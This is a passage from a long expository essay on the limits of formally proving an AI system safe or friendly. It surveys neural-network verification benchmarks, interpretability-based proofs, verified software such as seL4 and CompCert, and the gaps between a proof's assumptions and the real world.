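These theorems also show only that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them. This limitation matters less when a model has external memory. In 2023 the computer scientist Dale Schuurmans connected an existing language model to a memory it could read and write, and showed that the combination could simulate a universal Turing machine without changing the model's weights. To show this, he only had to check the model's responses to a finite list of prompts covering the machine's table of states. An AI agent that keeps files and runs in a loop is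 therefore best treated as a general program, and no algorithm can decide, for every task someone might give it, whether it will ever take a forbidden action.

Builders can still prove properties of the software around the model, such as an output filter, whatever the model's weights are. Proving properties of the model's own behavior is much harder, even for a single forward pass.

### How verifiers cut down the cases

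Verifiers try to settle many cases at once by calculating bounds. In the absolute-value network, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove that the output never exceeds 1, because the calculation doesn't use the fact that h₁ and h₂ can't both be positive for the same input.

The verifier can then split the problem into two cases. If x is zero or more, h₂ is 0 and the output is at most 1. If x is zero or less, h₁ is 0 and the output is again at most 1. These two cases are enough. In a large network, splitting this way can avoid an enormous number of cases, because many units stay on or stay off throughout the region of interest. This method, called branch and bound, splits a case only when the bounds are too loose to settle it. The best current tools combine it with tighter bounds that account for how each unit depends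 on the inputs.

Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues gave each tool thousands of tasks, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 94%. Vibecheck was close behind with 3,108. A team at Stony Brook University had built it in two months using the AI programming tool Claude Code.

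| Networks | Parameters in each | Proved by the winner | Refuted | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
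| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| All 24 groups in the main track | | 1,982 | 1,182 | 209 |

The aircraft networks show how quickly verification has improved. Their input is five measurements of two planes' positions and movements, and they advise the pilot whether to turn. When researchers first tried to verify them, some properties took days to check, and other checks never finished. Several tools now settle all 186 within a limit of about two minutes each, often in a few seconds.

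The overall rate of 94% needs careful interpretation, though. More than a third of the settled properties turned out to be false. Nearly a third of all the tasks concern two tiny sentence classifiers. One detects whether somebody is asking if they are talking to a robot, and the other detects requests for medical advice. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifier checks only the small network that takes those numbers as input. A counterexample is therefore a list of numbers that may not correspond to any sentence.

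Most of the image tasks concern robustness, meaning that the network gives a particular picture the same label under every small change to its pixels. This property is precise and useful, but it covers only that picture and slight variations of it. It also does not guarantee that the label is correct, so a network can be provably robust around a photograph of a cat that it labels a dog.

The verifiers themselves can also be wrong. Eight of the thirteen tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks, but the test's designers had already removed most of the cases with known counterexamples, so a false proof would have been hard to catch. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while real chips round numbers, so an output very close to the limit can fall on either side of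 it. The organisers hope eventually to require a checkable proof with every claim that a property holds, which would bring the competition close to proof-carrying code.

### Training a network to be verified

Builders can also train a network to be easier to verify by penalising loose bounds as well as wrong answers. This lets them design for verification without writing the weights themselves. Ladner and colleagues include figures for several networks trained this way to sort small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes.

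Training an image classifier for a guarantee against larger changes to its input made it considerably less accurate. One network, trained for changes of up to 2 levels out of 255 in each colour value, classified 83.5% of the original pictures correctly. A verifier could prove that it would classify 66.0% of the pictures correctly under every permitted change. A network of the same type trained for changes of up to 8 levels classified only 57.2% of the originals correctly, and 35.5% could be proved correct under every change of that size.

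Training networks this way didn't make verification fast either. Across six such networks, α,β-CROWN failed to settle about 5% of 60,000 tasks, even with 1,000 seconds for each. These networks classify small images, and a language model would be far harder to verify.

### Why language models are harder

GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, from 2025, has about a trillion. Kimi K2 has some 7,000 times as many parameters as VGG-16 and 13 million times as many as the largest network in the competition's transformer test. Memory is one obstacle to verifying models this large. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) point out in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that standard verifiers have to hold a network's weights and the numbers used for its bounds on one graphics processor. They adapt methods for training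 large models to spread the work over several processors.

Architecture matters as well as size. The 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, from 2019, is slightly smaller than VGG-16 but much harder to verify. GPT-2 is a transformer, and transformers use a mechanism called attention to control how much each token draws on the others. Attention multiplies numbers that both depend on the input, and simple bounding methods give ranges for the product that are too wide. For example, if x lies between −1 and 1, then x² lies between 0 and 1, but a method that treats the two factors as unrelated gives a range from −1 to 1.

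Attention then produces a set of weights that add up to 1, and a verifier can lose track of that too. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with three attention weights:

0.5 ≤ s₁ ≤ 0.7, 0.3 ≤ s₂ ≤ 0.5, 0.2 ≤ s₃ ≤ 0.4

The first two ranges alone would allow s₁ and s₂ to both be 0.5. But the weights must add up to 1, and the three lower limits already do, so the weights are exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and s₁ is the largest. Zhang and colleagues built a verifier that applies this constraint through the rest of the calculation.

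Zhang and colleagues tried to certify that GPT-2's choice of the next token stays the same when the numbers representing the prompt change very slightly. For 45 of 50 prompts, they certified that the preferred token would still beat the other 19 leading candidates. Against the full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, they succeeded for 20 of 50. They call these certificates sound, but part of the error bound comes from sampling, multiplied by a safety factor of two, so the certificates are strong evidence rather than a strict proof. By their own calibration, the permitted changes were also only a few per cent of the distance to the nearest different token, so the certificates don't cover changing even one word.

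A guarantee that a model's prediction will stay the same when a word is changed might be false. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym and found that GPT-2's prediction for the next token changed in 21% of cases. Some of these changes may be reasonable, since synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing, but the result shows how hard it is even to find a property that holds for such a model.

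Current verifiers can't handle the whole of GPT-2 in this setting, so Ladner and Althoff propose checking it block by block. For each block of layers, the verifier would prove that inputs in one range always produce outputs in another. If every block's outputs fall within the input range checked for the next block, the proofs combine into a proof about the whole model. But the ranges tend to widen from block to block, and in one of their GPT-2 tests, the range they had checked was about five times too small. They suggest tighter calculations, wider ranges, or retraining the blocks that cause trouble.

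### Shorter proofs from understanding

Without knowledge of how a network works, a verifier can only compute bounds and check cases. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal calculations produce its behaviour, might supply an explanation that a proof can use. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on small transformers trained to find the largest of K numbers.

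A simplified version shows how understanding can shorten a proof. Suppose the model reads four numbers, each from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and the crudest proof of accuracy runs the model on all of them. Now suppose that researchers look inside and find that the model gives each number t an attention score s(t), and outputs whichever number receives the most attention. Attention is proportional to e^s(t). If each number's score is at least 5 higher than the score of the number below it, the largest number receives a share of at least

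1 / (1 + 3e⁻⁵) ≈ 0.98

The model is therefore right on every input, and the proof needs only 63 comparisons between neighbouring scores.

Trained models are messier than this, so the proofs usually guarantee a minimum accuracy instead of perfect accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method as a verifier that takes a model's weights and an explanation of how the model works, and returns a worst-case bound on performance. Good explanations give tighter bounds and shorter proofs. As with proof-carrying code, a bad explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because the verifier checks the explanation against the weights.

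In a 2024 follow-up, Wu, Jaburi, Drori and Gross studied networks with one hidden layer that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. They used their explanation of how the networks worked to prove at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, in about a third of the time needed to check every input. The time saved was modest because there were only 14,400 inputs, but explanations from earlier research had given no useful guarantee of accuracy.

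Gross and colleagues identify "compounding structureless errors" as a key obstacle. An explanation of a trained network is nearly always approximate, and each part of the network does something slightly different from what the explanation predicts. If there are 100 such discrepancies of up to 0.01 each, with no known pattern, a proof has to allow for them all having the same sign and adding up to 1. When this happens in layer after layer, the final guarantee can become worthless.

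Researchers often explain larger models by training a simpler stand-in for one part of the network and interpreting the stand-in instead. Ladner and Althoff measured how far such stand-ins could depart from GPT-2 when words in a prompt could be replaced by synonyms, and found large gaps, especially in later layers. Retraining one stand-in with verification in mind reduced the proven limit on its error by about 90%. Even so, of the 20 features that best described what the model was doing on a given prompt, only two or three could be proved to remain in the top 20.

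Another approach is to change the model until it matches the explanation. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) takes a small mechanism for handling quotation marks in GPT-2, replaces it with a symbolic program, and then adjusts the model around it. The replacement has several proven properties on a fixed set of 1,280 prompts. The original GPT-2 remains unverified, as the paper acknowledges, and the method amounts to putting a designed part into a trained system.

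### Estimates instead of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest that it may help not to assume the worst about every unexplained error. If the 100 discrepancies above are independent and as likely to be positive as negative, their total will usually be around 0.1, not 1. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, has tried to turn this reasoning into a general method. Christiano, Neyman and Xu describe a heuristic estimator in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). It treats quantities as independent until somebody supplies an argument that they are related, and then revises its estimate.

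Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes, is a good example. Near two million, about one number in 14.5 is prime. An even number of that size can be split into two parts in about a million ways. If the two parts were prime independently of each other, about 4,750 of those splits would consist of two primes, and the chance of finding none would be negligible. This is good reason, though not proof, to expect that a program searching for a counterexample will never find one.

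The same calculation also predicts thousands of ways to write an odd number of that size as the sum of two primes, but there is at most one, because one of the primes must be even and 2 is the only even prime. The estimator can correct its prediction once someone points this out. A valid proof never needs correcting, and losing that guarantee is the main drawback of accepting an estimate instead. An estimator that has missed one important relationship inside an AI could give a high-confidence but wrong answer about whether the AI is safe.

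Neyman's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) asks whether surprising good behaviour always has a short explanation. Suppose a reversible circuit turns 3n bits into 3n bits, and no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. By chance, about 2ⁿ of the 2²ⁿ inputs ending in n zeros should give such an output. For none to do so would be an astonishing coincidence unless some structure in the circuit explained it.

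Neyman conjectures that some fast checker accepts a reasonably short piece of advice for every circuit with this property, but accepts no advice for 99% of random circuits. The advice is like a proof but weaker, because the checker may occasionally accept a circuit that lacks the property. If something similar held for neural networks, there would be a short explanation for why a given AI never misbehaved, and training might be able to find that explanation along with the weights.

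Practice is far behind. In January 2026 Hilton, also of the Alignment Research Center, introduced a collection of very small trained networks in *AlgZoo*. One family had learned to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. Researchers at the center could explain versions with 10 and 32 parameters, but not yet one with 432.

### Agarwal's two barriers

Agarwal argues that two separate barriers prevent anyone from certifying alignment over an unlimited range of inputs. The first is computational. A sound and complete verifier can't also be fast, because checking ReLU networks is NP-hard and checking Turing-complete systems is undecidable. For ReLU networks, this assumes that NP-complete problems have no fast solution, as is generally believed.

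The second barrier is statistical. A fast verifier can test only a limited number of inputs, and a good system and a bad one may behave identically on all of them. Agarwal's example is a program that reads a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is above a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. The program counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Programs with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so a tester who tries none of those inputs can't tell the programs apart. Any n tests leave a gap of at least 1/(n + 1) between neighbouring test points or at one end of the range. If the boundary between good and bad programs lies in the middle of that gap, a sound tester has to reject every good program whose threshold falls in the half below the boundary. With nine tests, that half can cover 5% of the whole range.

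This is a real limit on testing, but Agarwal applies it to all verification. A verifier that receives the program can read θ and compare it with 0.05 without running any tests. Agarwal also claims that the statistical barrier would remain even if NP-complete problems had fast solutions. That is wrong for a verifier that reads the weights, because with fast solutions it could quickly check any linear property of a ReLU network over a continuous region, even though the region contains infinitely many inputs.

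In Agarwal's experiment, a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units was supposed to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region. A verifier using simple ranges could certify this for up to 49% of the region, but was inconclusive at 64% and above. For the whole square, it could guarantee only an output of at least 0.0002. The simple method of calculating ranges caused this gap, though Agarwal presents it as an unavoidable result of the statistical barrier. Each hidden unit switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines divide a square into at most 529 pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so a computer could settle the question for the whole square almost instantly.

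The practical advice in the paper survives these objections. Agarwal describes three kinds of assurance that remain possible:

- Exact verification can be sound and complete if people accept that it may take exponentially long. This suits small parts of a system, such as a controller.
- Bounded verification is sound and fast, but covers only a limited region of inputs. People then have to make sure that the system really stays in that region.
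- Statistical assurance works for systems of any size, but may approve a bad one. Its error rate is hard to know when nobody can measure alignment directly.

Agarwal asks anyone who makes a safety claim to say which of these they are offering, what it covers and what it leaves out. For example, OpenAI's statement that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content covered only results on internal tests and guaranteed nothing about the model's behaviour elsewhere. Statistical assurance is the only one of the three that anyone can currently provide for the behaviour of a leading language model as a whole.

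## What has it taken to prove real software correct?

People who think builders could prove an AI friendly often point to chips and operating systems, whose designers sometimes choose a structure they can verify. For software, the two best-known examples are seL4, the core program of an operating system, and CompCert, a compiler. Both are much simpler than an AI, but they show how much work it takes to prove a useful program correct and how well the proof holds up when the program is used.

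### An operating system kernel

An operating system's kernel has unrestricted access to the hardware, so one bug in it can undermine every program on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that does only a few basic jobs, such as controlling access to memory and passing messages, and leaves the rest to ordinary programs. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe in *seL4* how they proved it correct. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C code and 600 lines of assembly language, which is close to the processor's own instructions.

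The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The most abstract one gives the permitted effects of each operation. For example, its rule for sharing out the processor is to run any program that is ready, or none. The second description adds the method, which is to keep queues of programs in order of priority. The third is the C code. Klein and colleagues proved that each description refines the one above it, meaning that it never does anything the higher one forbids. To do this, they defined a relation R between the states of the two levels and proved that every step preserves it:

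If R(σ, s) holds and the lower level can step from s to s′, then the higher level can step from σ to some σ′ for which R(σ′, s′) holds.

If R holds at the start, by induction every run of the C code matches a run that the specification allows. The proof covers all possible behaviour by programs running on the kernel, including malicious ones, because its model lets them make any change to memory they can access.

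The kernel therefore never crashes, and never gets stuck in an endless loop when a program asks it for something. These guarantees depend on the 2009 proof's assumptions that the hardware, the compiler, the assembly code and about 1,200 lines of startup code were correct.

Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years, and proving it correct took about 20. Nine of those 20 went into tools that other projects could use. The proof has 200,000 lines in Isabelle, a program for writing and checking proofs. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, estimates that the proof would fill 3,500 printed pages. It covers about 7,500 lines of C, an average of about 27 lines of proof per line of code. Klein and colleagues expected a second kernel of this kind to take only eight person-years, including the proof.

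Most of the work went into proving more than 150 invariants, such as "every reference to a program's control record leads to a real control record". Every operation has to preserve all of them, so the effort of verifying a change depends less on its length than on how many invariants it affects. One new operation that combined existing ones took a day to design and write, and less than a week to verify. A new kind of single-use permission changed less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify, because it broke invariants throughout the kernel.

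The C proof also uncovered 144 defects in the code. Student projects and an effort to adapt the kernel to another processor had found 16 others before work on the proof began in earnest. Most of the 144 had simple causes, such as typing errors or a misread specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or made it insecure.

According to the seL4 project, nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since the team finished the proof in 2009. Over the same period, people have found small defects in every category of unproved code and assumption, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware and the compiler.

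### A compiler and its rivals

A compiler translates a program from the language people write into instructions for a processor. A faulty one can ruin a correct program without any warning. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, presents CompCert, which translates a large part of C and comes with a machine-checked proof of the following theorem:

For every source program S and behaviour B, if the compiler turns S into C, and S behaves as B without any undefined operation, then C also behaves as B.

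Leroy needed a theorem only about the pairs of source and compiled programs that CompCert produces, not a method for comparing arbitrary programs. CompCert works in 14 small passes, each making a limited kind of change, and proving that every pass preserves behaviour proves that the whole chain does. The theorem allows the compiler to report an error and produce nothing, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it. Leroy therefore leaves it to ordinary testing to show whether CompCert accepts enough programs.

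The work on CompCert took about three person-years and 42,000 lines in Coq, which is both a programming language and a proof checker. The compiler's algorithms made up 14% of those lines and the correctness proof 76%. By the time of Leroy's *Verifying a compiler* (2011), the totals had reached 50,000 lines and four person-years. In the original tests, programs compiled with CompCert ran about 12% slower than with GCC, a widely used compiler, at its second level of optimisation.

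An independent group then looked for bugs in it. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues describe Csmith, a tool they wrote to generate random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and checked whether the outputs differed. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code at least once. For example, one version of GCC compiled a comparison so that 1 counted as greater than 255.

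CompCert still had some bugs. Six caused wrong results and were in the front end, the part that first reads the C program. The proof didn't yet cover that part. Two others produced an instruction containing a number too large for its 16-bit field. The formal description of the processor had left out that limit, so the proof held only for a processor without it. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected the instruction. Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's middle section after about six years of processor time, though they had found bugs in that section of every other compiler they tested.

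CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to more of the front end. A proof separates verified claims from assumptions, which helps people decide where to test and what to prove next.

### Sixteen bugs in verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In a distributed system, several computers hold copies of the same data, and the protocols that keep those copies consistent despite crashes and lost messages are notoriously hard to get right. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the verified protocols and found 16 bugs, none of which were in the protocols themselves.

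| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the system to the network and disk | 11 | A server erased its old snapshot of the data before safely saving the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specifications | 2 | A check repeated a condition that the program had just tested, so it could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success when the program searching for a proof had crashed |
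| The protocols | 0 | |

Nine of the 11 bugs in the first row could make a server crash or hang. The connecting code was only a few hundred lines long, but the proofs relied on assumptions about it, including that the network never delivers a message twice. One crash did occur inside code generated from a verified program. A server rejoined after missing more than 500,000 requests while offline, and the function that listed them ran out of memory. The function's logic was correct, but the proof didn't cover how much memory it would need.

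The other specification bug is disputed. IronFleet contains code to stop a repeated request from taking effect twice, which matters if the request is to transfer money. Fonseca and colleagues disabled that protection by changing seven lines, and the altered system still passed verification. The developers replied that their specification had never included the protection. Both sides agreed about what the theorem covered, but a customer who heard only that the system was "verified" could easily have assumed that the theorem covered more.

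Over one year, users of four well-known unverified systems reported 12 protocol bugs. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the numbers directly, because those systems are larger and have far more users. Still, the absence of protocol bugs in all three verified systems is hard to explain unless the proofs worked. In seL4, CompCert and these three systems, the verified parts were extremely reliable, and nearly all the problems came from assumptions about everything around them.

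### Why a huge proof needs little trust

The proof is more than twenty times as long as the 8,700 lines of C it verifies, but as with any formal proof, a reader needs to trust only the proof checker, the specification and the stated assumptions. Isabelle can export its proofs for a small, independent checker, and Coq passes each finished proof to a small kernel that checks it again.

CompCert applies the same principle to the pass that assigns values to registers, the processor's few fast storage slots. Any two values in use at the same time must go in different registers. With 100 values and 32 registers, there are 32¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁵⁰, possible assignments, and finding a good one takes clever code that is difficult to verify. But checking an assignment takes at most 4,950 comparisons, one for each pair of values. Leroy therefore left the search to unverified code and proved only the checker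 correct. If the search returns an invalid assignment, the compiler stops instead of producing a bad program.

A sound checker doesn't help if the software around it misreports its result. The build tool in the table read the verifier's message that there were no errors but missed a second message that the prover had crashed. It would have accepted a program with a supposed proof of an obviously false statement. The serious tool bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were all outside the parts that reason about proofs. They recommend that tools report failure whenever anything unexpected happens. Proof-carrying code has this advantage because a crash leaves the consumer with no proof to accept.

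Omohundro (2013), in *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof*, raises a deeper problem, which the Unix pioneer Ken Thompson described. A doctored compiler can insert a secret back door into an operating system and insert the same doctoring into every new copy of the compiler. The source code of both programs shows no sign of tampering, so a proof about it would be correct but wouldn't reveal the back door. Omohundro proposes proving every level of a system, starting from proof checkers short enough for people to inspect. seL4 has moved in this direction by extending its proofs, in some configurations, to the binary code that the processor runs, so those proofs no longer assume that the compiler is correct.

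### Programs written to suit the proof

seL4 and CompCert were short programs, with fewer than 10,000 lines of code to verify in each. They also had crisp specifications. A compiler has to preserve behaviour, and the abstract description of seL4 took about four person-months to write, because the team already knew what a microkernel should do.

Both teams also wrote their code to make the proof easier. The seL4 programmers gave up several ordinary features of C, including "goto" statements and calls through function pointers. Their kernel used a single processor, because proofs about programs that run at the same time are much harder. It also handled most interruptions from devices only at a few chosen points. During the proof of the C code, the team made 54 changes solely to make the proof easier. Leroy rewrote standard compiler algorithms so that they never modified data in place, which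 made them easier to reason about in Coq.

These restrictions slowed seL4 surprisingly little. Passing a message took 224 processor cycles, compared with 206 in a similar kernel with hand-written assembly code, though in 2009 the proof did not yet cover the fast version of seL4's code. A project at UCLA in the 1970s had to simplify its kernel so much for verification that it ran about ten times slower. Klein and colleagues recommend their design process even to people who don't intend to prove their software correct, because it made the kernel simpler and cheaper to write.

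The analogy with AI is weaker in another respect. The seL4 team kept the proof manageable partly by moving difficult decisions out of the kernel. The kernel enforces limits on memory, for example, but other programs decide how much each program gets. Klein and colleagues therefore had to prove only that the mechanism worked, not that any policy for using it was sensible. In an AI, much of the intelligence would lie in decisions of that kind. seL4 is good evidence that people could build a verified enclosure or output filter for an AI, but much weaker evidence that they could verify the AI's judgement.

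### How AI has changed the price

By the 2009 figures, proving seL4 correct took about nine times as much work as writing it. That was a strong objection to verifying anything large, especially a system that changes every week, but AI has greatly weakened the objection.

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave language models 12,504 formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verification tool for the language Rust) and 27% in Lean. Each language had its own set of tasks, so the rates can't be compared directly across languages. On the narrower job of verifying Dafny programs, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% in a year.

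Models did much worse when they had to produce everything themselves. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) cites results for o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, on 189 programming tasks in Lean. o3 got the code right in 72.6% of cases, the specification in 52.3%, and the proof in 4.9%.

By late 2026 AI could write proofs on a much larger scale. The seL4 team wrote about 10,000 lines of proof per person-year, and at that rate the 17 million lines of Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have taken 1,700 person-years. The comparison is rough, because the languages differ and AI may write longer proofs than people would. Three days after that proof appeared, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP conjectured in the late 1970s. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026),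 by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, reports that both have versions in Lean.

These were mathematical proofs of fixed statements that turned out to be true. Software usually has bugs, and no amount of labour can prove a buggy program correct. An AI that verified a new kernel would also have to repair the code, and perhaps redesign it, as the seL4 team did, which is a reason to let AI do both jobs. It no longer seems reasonable to reject a proposed proof just because it would be hundreds of thousands of lines long, or because people would have to redo it after each change.

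### Verified against what?

Easily produced proofs are much less useful if nobody has specified what the program should do. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, tested a published method in which a language model writes a program in Dafny, has it verified and translates it into Python. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten attempts at each of the 164 short programming problems in HumanEval. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs.

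Of the accepted programs, 94.7% contained no statement of what the output should be. For these, the verifier had confirmed only more basic things, such as that the program would finish. Only 1.9% had a guarantee that referred to a separately defined specification. The example in the model's instructions didn't include such a guarantee either, so the omission wasn't a trick. Vempaty and colleagues point out that a guarantee can be good without referring to a separate definition. Still, it would be a serious mistake to read "99.1% verified" as "99.1% proved to give the right answer".

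Even a program that refers to a specification may have a weak one, like the first specification for Abs, which a program that always returns 0 could meet. Vempaty and colleagues built their own system, which rejects any program whose guarantee doesn't mention a separate specification. On two sets of problems in Rust, 11.5% and 14.8% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests. Some of those failures might be due to faulty tests or translation, but weak specifications are the obvious explanation. On the harder set of 687 problems, only 7.8% of all attempts succeeded from start to finish. The best previously published figure was 5.5%, for GPT-5.5, though the two systems had different procedures and budgets. These rates are far below the 82% that Bursuc and colleagues reported for Dafny, where the models received the specification ready-made. The problems and languages also differed,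 so the missing specification explains only part of the gap.

Vempaty and colleagues recommend testing a specification by turning it into a program and running it on known right and wrong answers. If it accepts a wrong answer, it is too weak. Fonseca and colleagues instead damage the code on purpose and see whether it still passes verification, which is how they demonstrated the gap in IronFleet's specification. AI can reduce the work in both kinds of test, but somebody still has to recognise a wrong answer or a harmful change. This is much harder for friendliness than for the absolute value of a number, where errors are easy to spot.

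## What would a finished proof leave unproved?

Suppose some builders have designed a useful AI, and a computer has checked their proof that it is friendly. Their theorem will be conditional. If H describes the hardware, W describes the world and S is the specification, it will have the form

T ⊢ (H ∧ W) → S

In words, the AI meets its specification if the hardware and the world behave as described. To count on a good outcome, people also need four things that the theorem doesn't establish:

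- An AI that meets S really does act for people's good.
- W is true of the actual world, at least in the respects that matter.
- The actual machine behaves as H describes.
- The proof has no mistake in it, and neither does the checker that accepted it.

Nearly all the known failures of verified software came from gaps like these. The gaps would be wider for an AI that acts in the world, because W would have to cover much more than a network and a disk.

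### Friendly in the machine, friendly in the world

The theorem Yudkowsky wanted in 2010 avoids most of W by covering only the AI's reasoning. Goertzel called this internal friendliness, and valued it mainly as a step toward physical friendliness. In the series of posts that includes *The GOLEM Eats the Chinese Parent*, he argued that no proof could make physical friendliness certain, because every law of science is an extrapolation from a finite set of observations. A physicist in the 1800s could have reasoned flawlessly from the physics of the day that nuclear weapons were impossible, and been wrong because a premise was false.

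In Goertzel's extreme example, aliens destroy any planet that produces a being with an IQ over 1000, so an internally friendly AI could get everybody killed through no fault of its own. He thought it reasonable to rule out such cases by assumption, as long as people state the assumption. He also imagined putting the AI and a population of uploaded human minds inside one computer. Their whole world would then be a program that a proof could cover, but somebody outside could still attack the computer.

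*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Goertzel's later remark that a proof's relevance "might go out the window when physics next gets revised" to support the view that nobody could prove a safe system safe. That goes too far, because engineers still design bridges with Newton's laws, whose later revisions hardly matter at the speeds and sizes of bridges. Ignorance about people and living things is a more pressing problem than undiscovered physics.

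### "Provably secure" codes

Cryptographers have decades of experience with proofs that guarantee less than they appear to. In a 2013 post on the limits of proof, MIRI used cryptography as a warning about proofs of friendliness.

In 1979 Michael Rabin published an encryption system with a proof of security. The recipient picks two large secret primes and publishes their product, n. To send a message m, a number below n, the sender squares m, divides the result by n and sends the remainder. Anyone who knows the primes can work back to m. Rabin proved that anyone who can do so without the primes can also factor n, which mathematicians believe is very hard.

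A small example shows how the proof works. Let n be 77, and suppose an attacker has a way to decrypt messages. We choose a number, say 10, and square it. Dividing 100 by 77 leaves a remainder of 23, so we ask the attacker to decrypt 23. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave this remainder, namely 10, 32, 45 and 67. The attacker can't tell which one we started from, so there is an even chance that the answer is 32 or 45. If it is 32, we subtract 10 and get 22, which shares the factor 11 with 77, so we have factored n.

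Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, so the theorem gives only conditional security. Ron Rivest soon found a worse problem. An attacker who can trick the user into decrypting a number the attacker chose can break the whole system by carrying out Rabin's proof, with the user doing the decryption. Rabin's proof was correct, but his definition of security left out this kind of attack.

Other attackers have used a system's error messages, or measured how much power a computer draws while it decrypts. Sometimes the proof itself is wrong. In 2007 Boldyreva and colleagues published a "provably secure" digital signature scheme, and two years later Hwang and colleagues showed that it was easy to break. The four-page proof of one theorem contained an error that nobody had noticed.

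MIRI concluded that a proof of friendliness would also raise confidence without giving a guarantee, since nobody can be certain that the specification is right or that the reasoning has no errors. It expected friendliness to be much harder to specify than security, because it involves a lot of philosophy and "humans are notoriously bad at philosophy". A reader with a background in cryptography, commenting on Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* (2024), recalled that cryptography took decades to define concepts that seem much simpler.

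Friendliness is also harder to test than the security of a cryptographic scheme. Rivals can attack a published scheme for years before anybody relies on it, and when one of them forges a signature, everyone agrees that the scheme has failed. People agree much less about whether an AI has acted for their good. Some failures might take years to show, and a sufficiently powerful AI might not give anyone a chance to correct the specification afterwards.

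### Mistakes in the proof and faults in the machine

Errors in the proof are now probably the smallest of the four gaps, though they are common in ordinary mathematics. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* reports that Ralph Boas, an editor of *Mathematical Reviews*, said most new results are true but perhaps half the proofs are plain wrong. Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting David Hilbert's papers for a German collected edition, and she could repair all but one without major changes to the theorems.

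We would be unwise to expect the same luck with friendliness. Mathematicians seem to have developed a good sense of which claims are likely to be true by working in fields with many settled results. Nobody has a comparable record of judging AI designs. But a computer would check a modern proof of friendliness, which would remove most of the risk that Boas described. People could then concentrate on whether the builders proved the right statement, which *Asking the Right Question* (2026) calls the short, human-readable end of the argument.

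*The Existential Risk of Math Errors* also has a story about what such a check leaves out. During the Manhattan Project, a colleague asked the mathematician Richard Hamming to check a calculation of the probability that the test bomb would ignite the whole atmosphere. Hamming found the arithmetic apparently correct but couldn't vouch for the formulas for oxygen and nitrogen, since nobody could have done experiments at those energies. The colleague replied that he wanted Hamming to check the arithmetic, not the physics. Likewise, a proof checker checks the steps of a proof without testing whether its assumptions are true of the real world.

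Physics can also invalidate a proof about software. Suppose we prove from a computer's circuit diagram that a program can't change memory cell 2. In an attack called Rowhammer, the program rapidly rewrites cells 1 and 3, and the electrical disturbance changes cell 2 anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares use this example in *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their answer to the title's question is "No". They think a literal proof that a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle, and they object to building a superintelligence now because they expect disaster, not because a small risk remains. Yudkowsky had already excluded physical outcomes from his theorem in 2010, so this is less of a reversal than it might appear.

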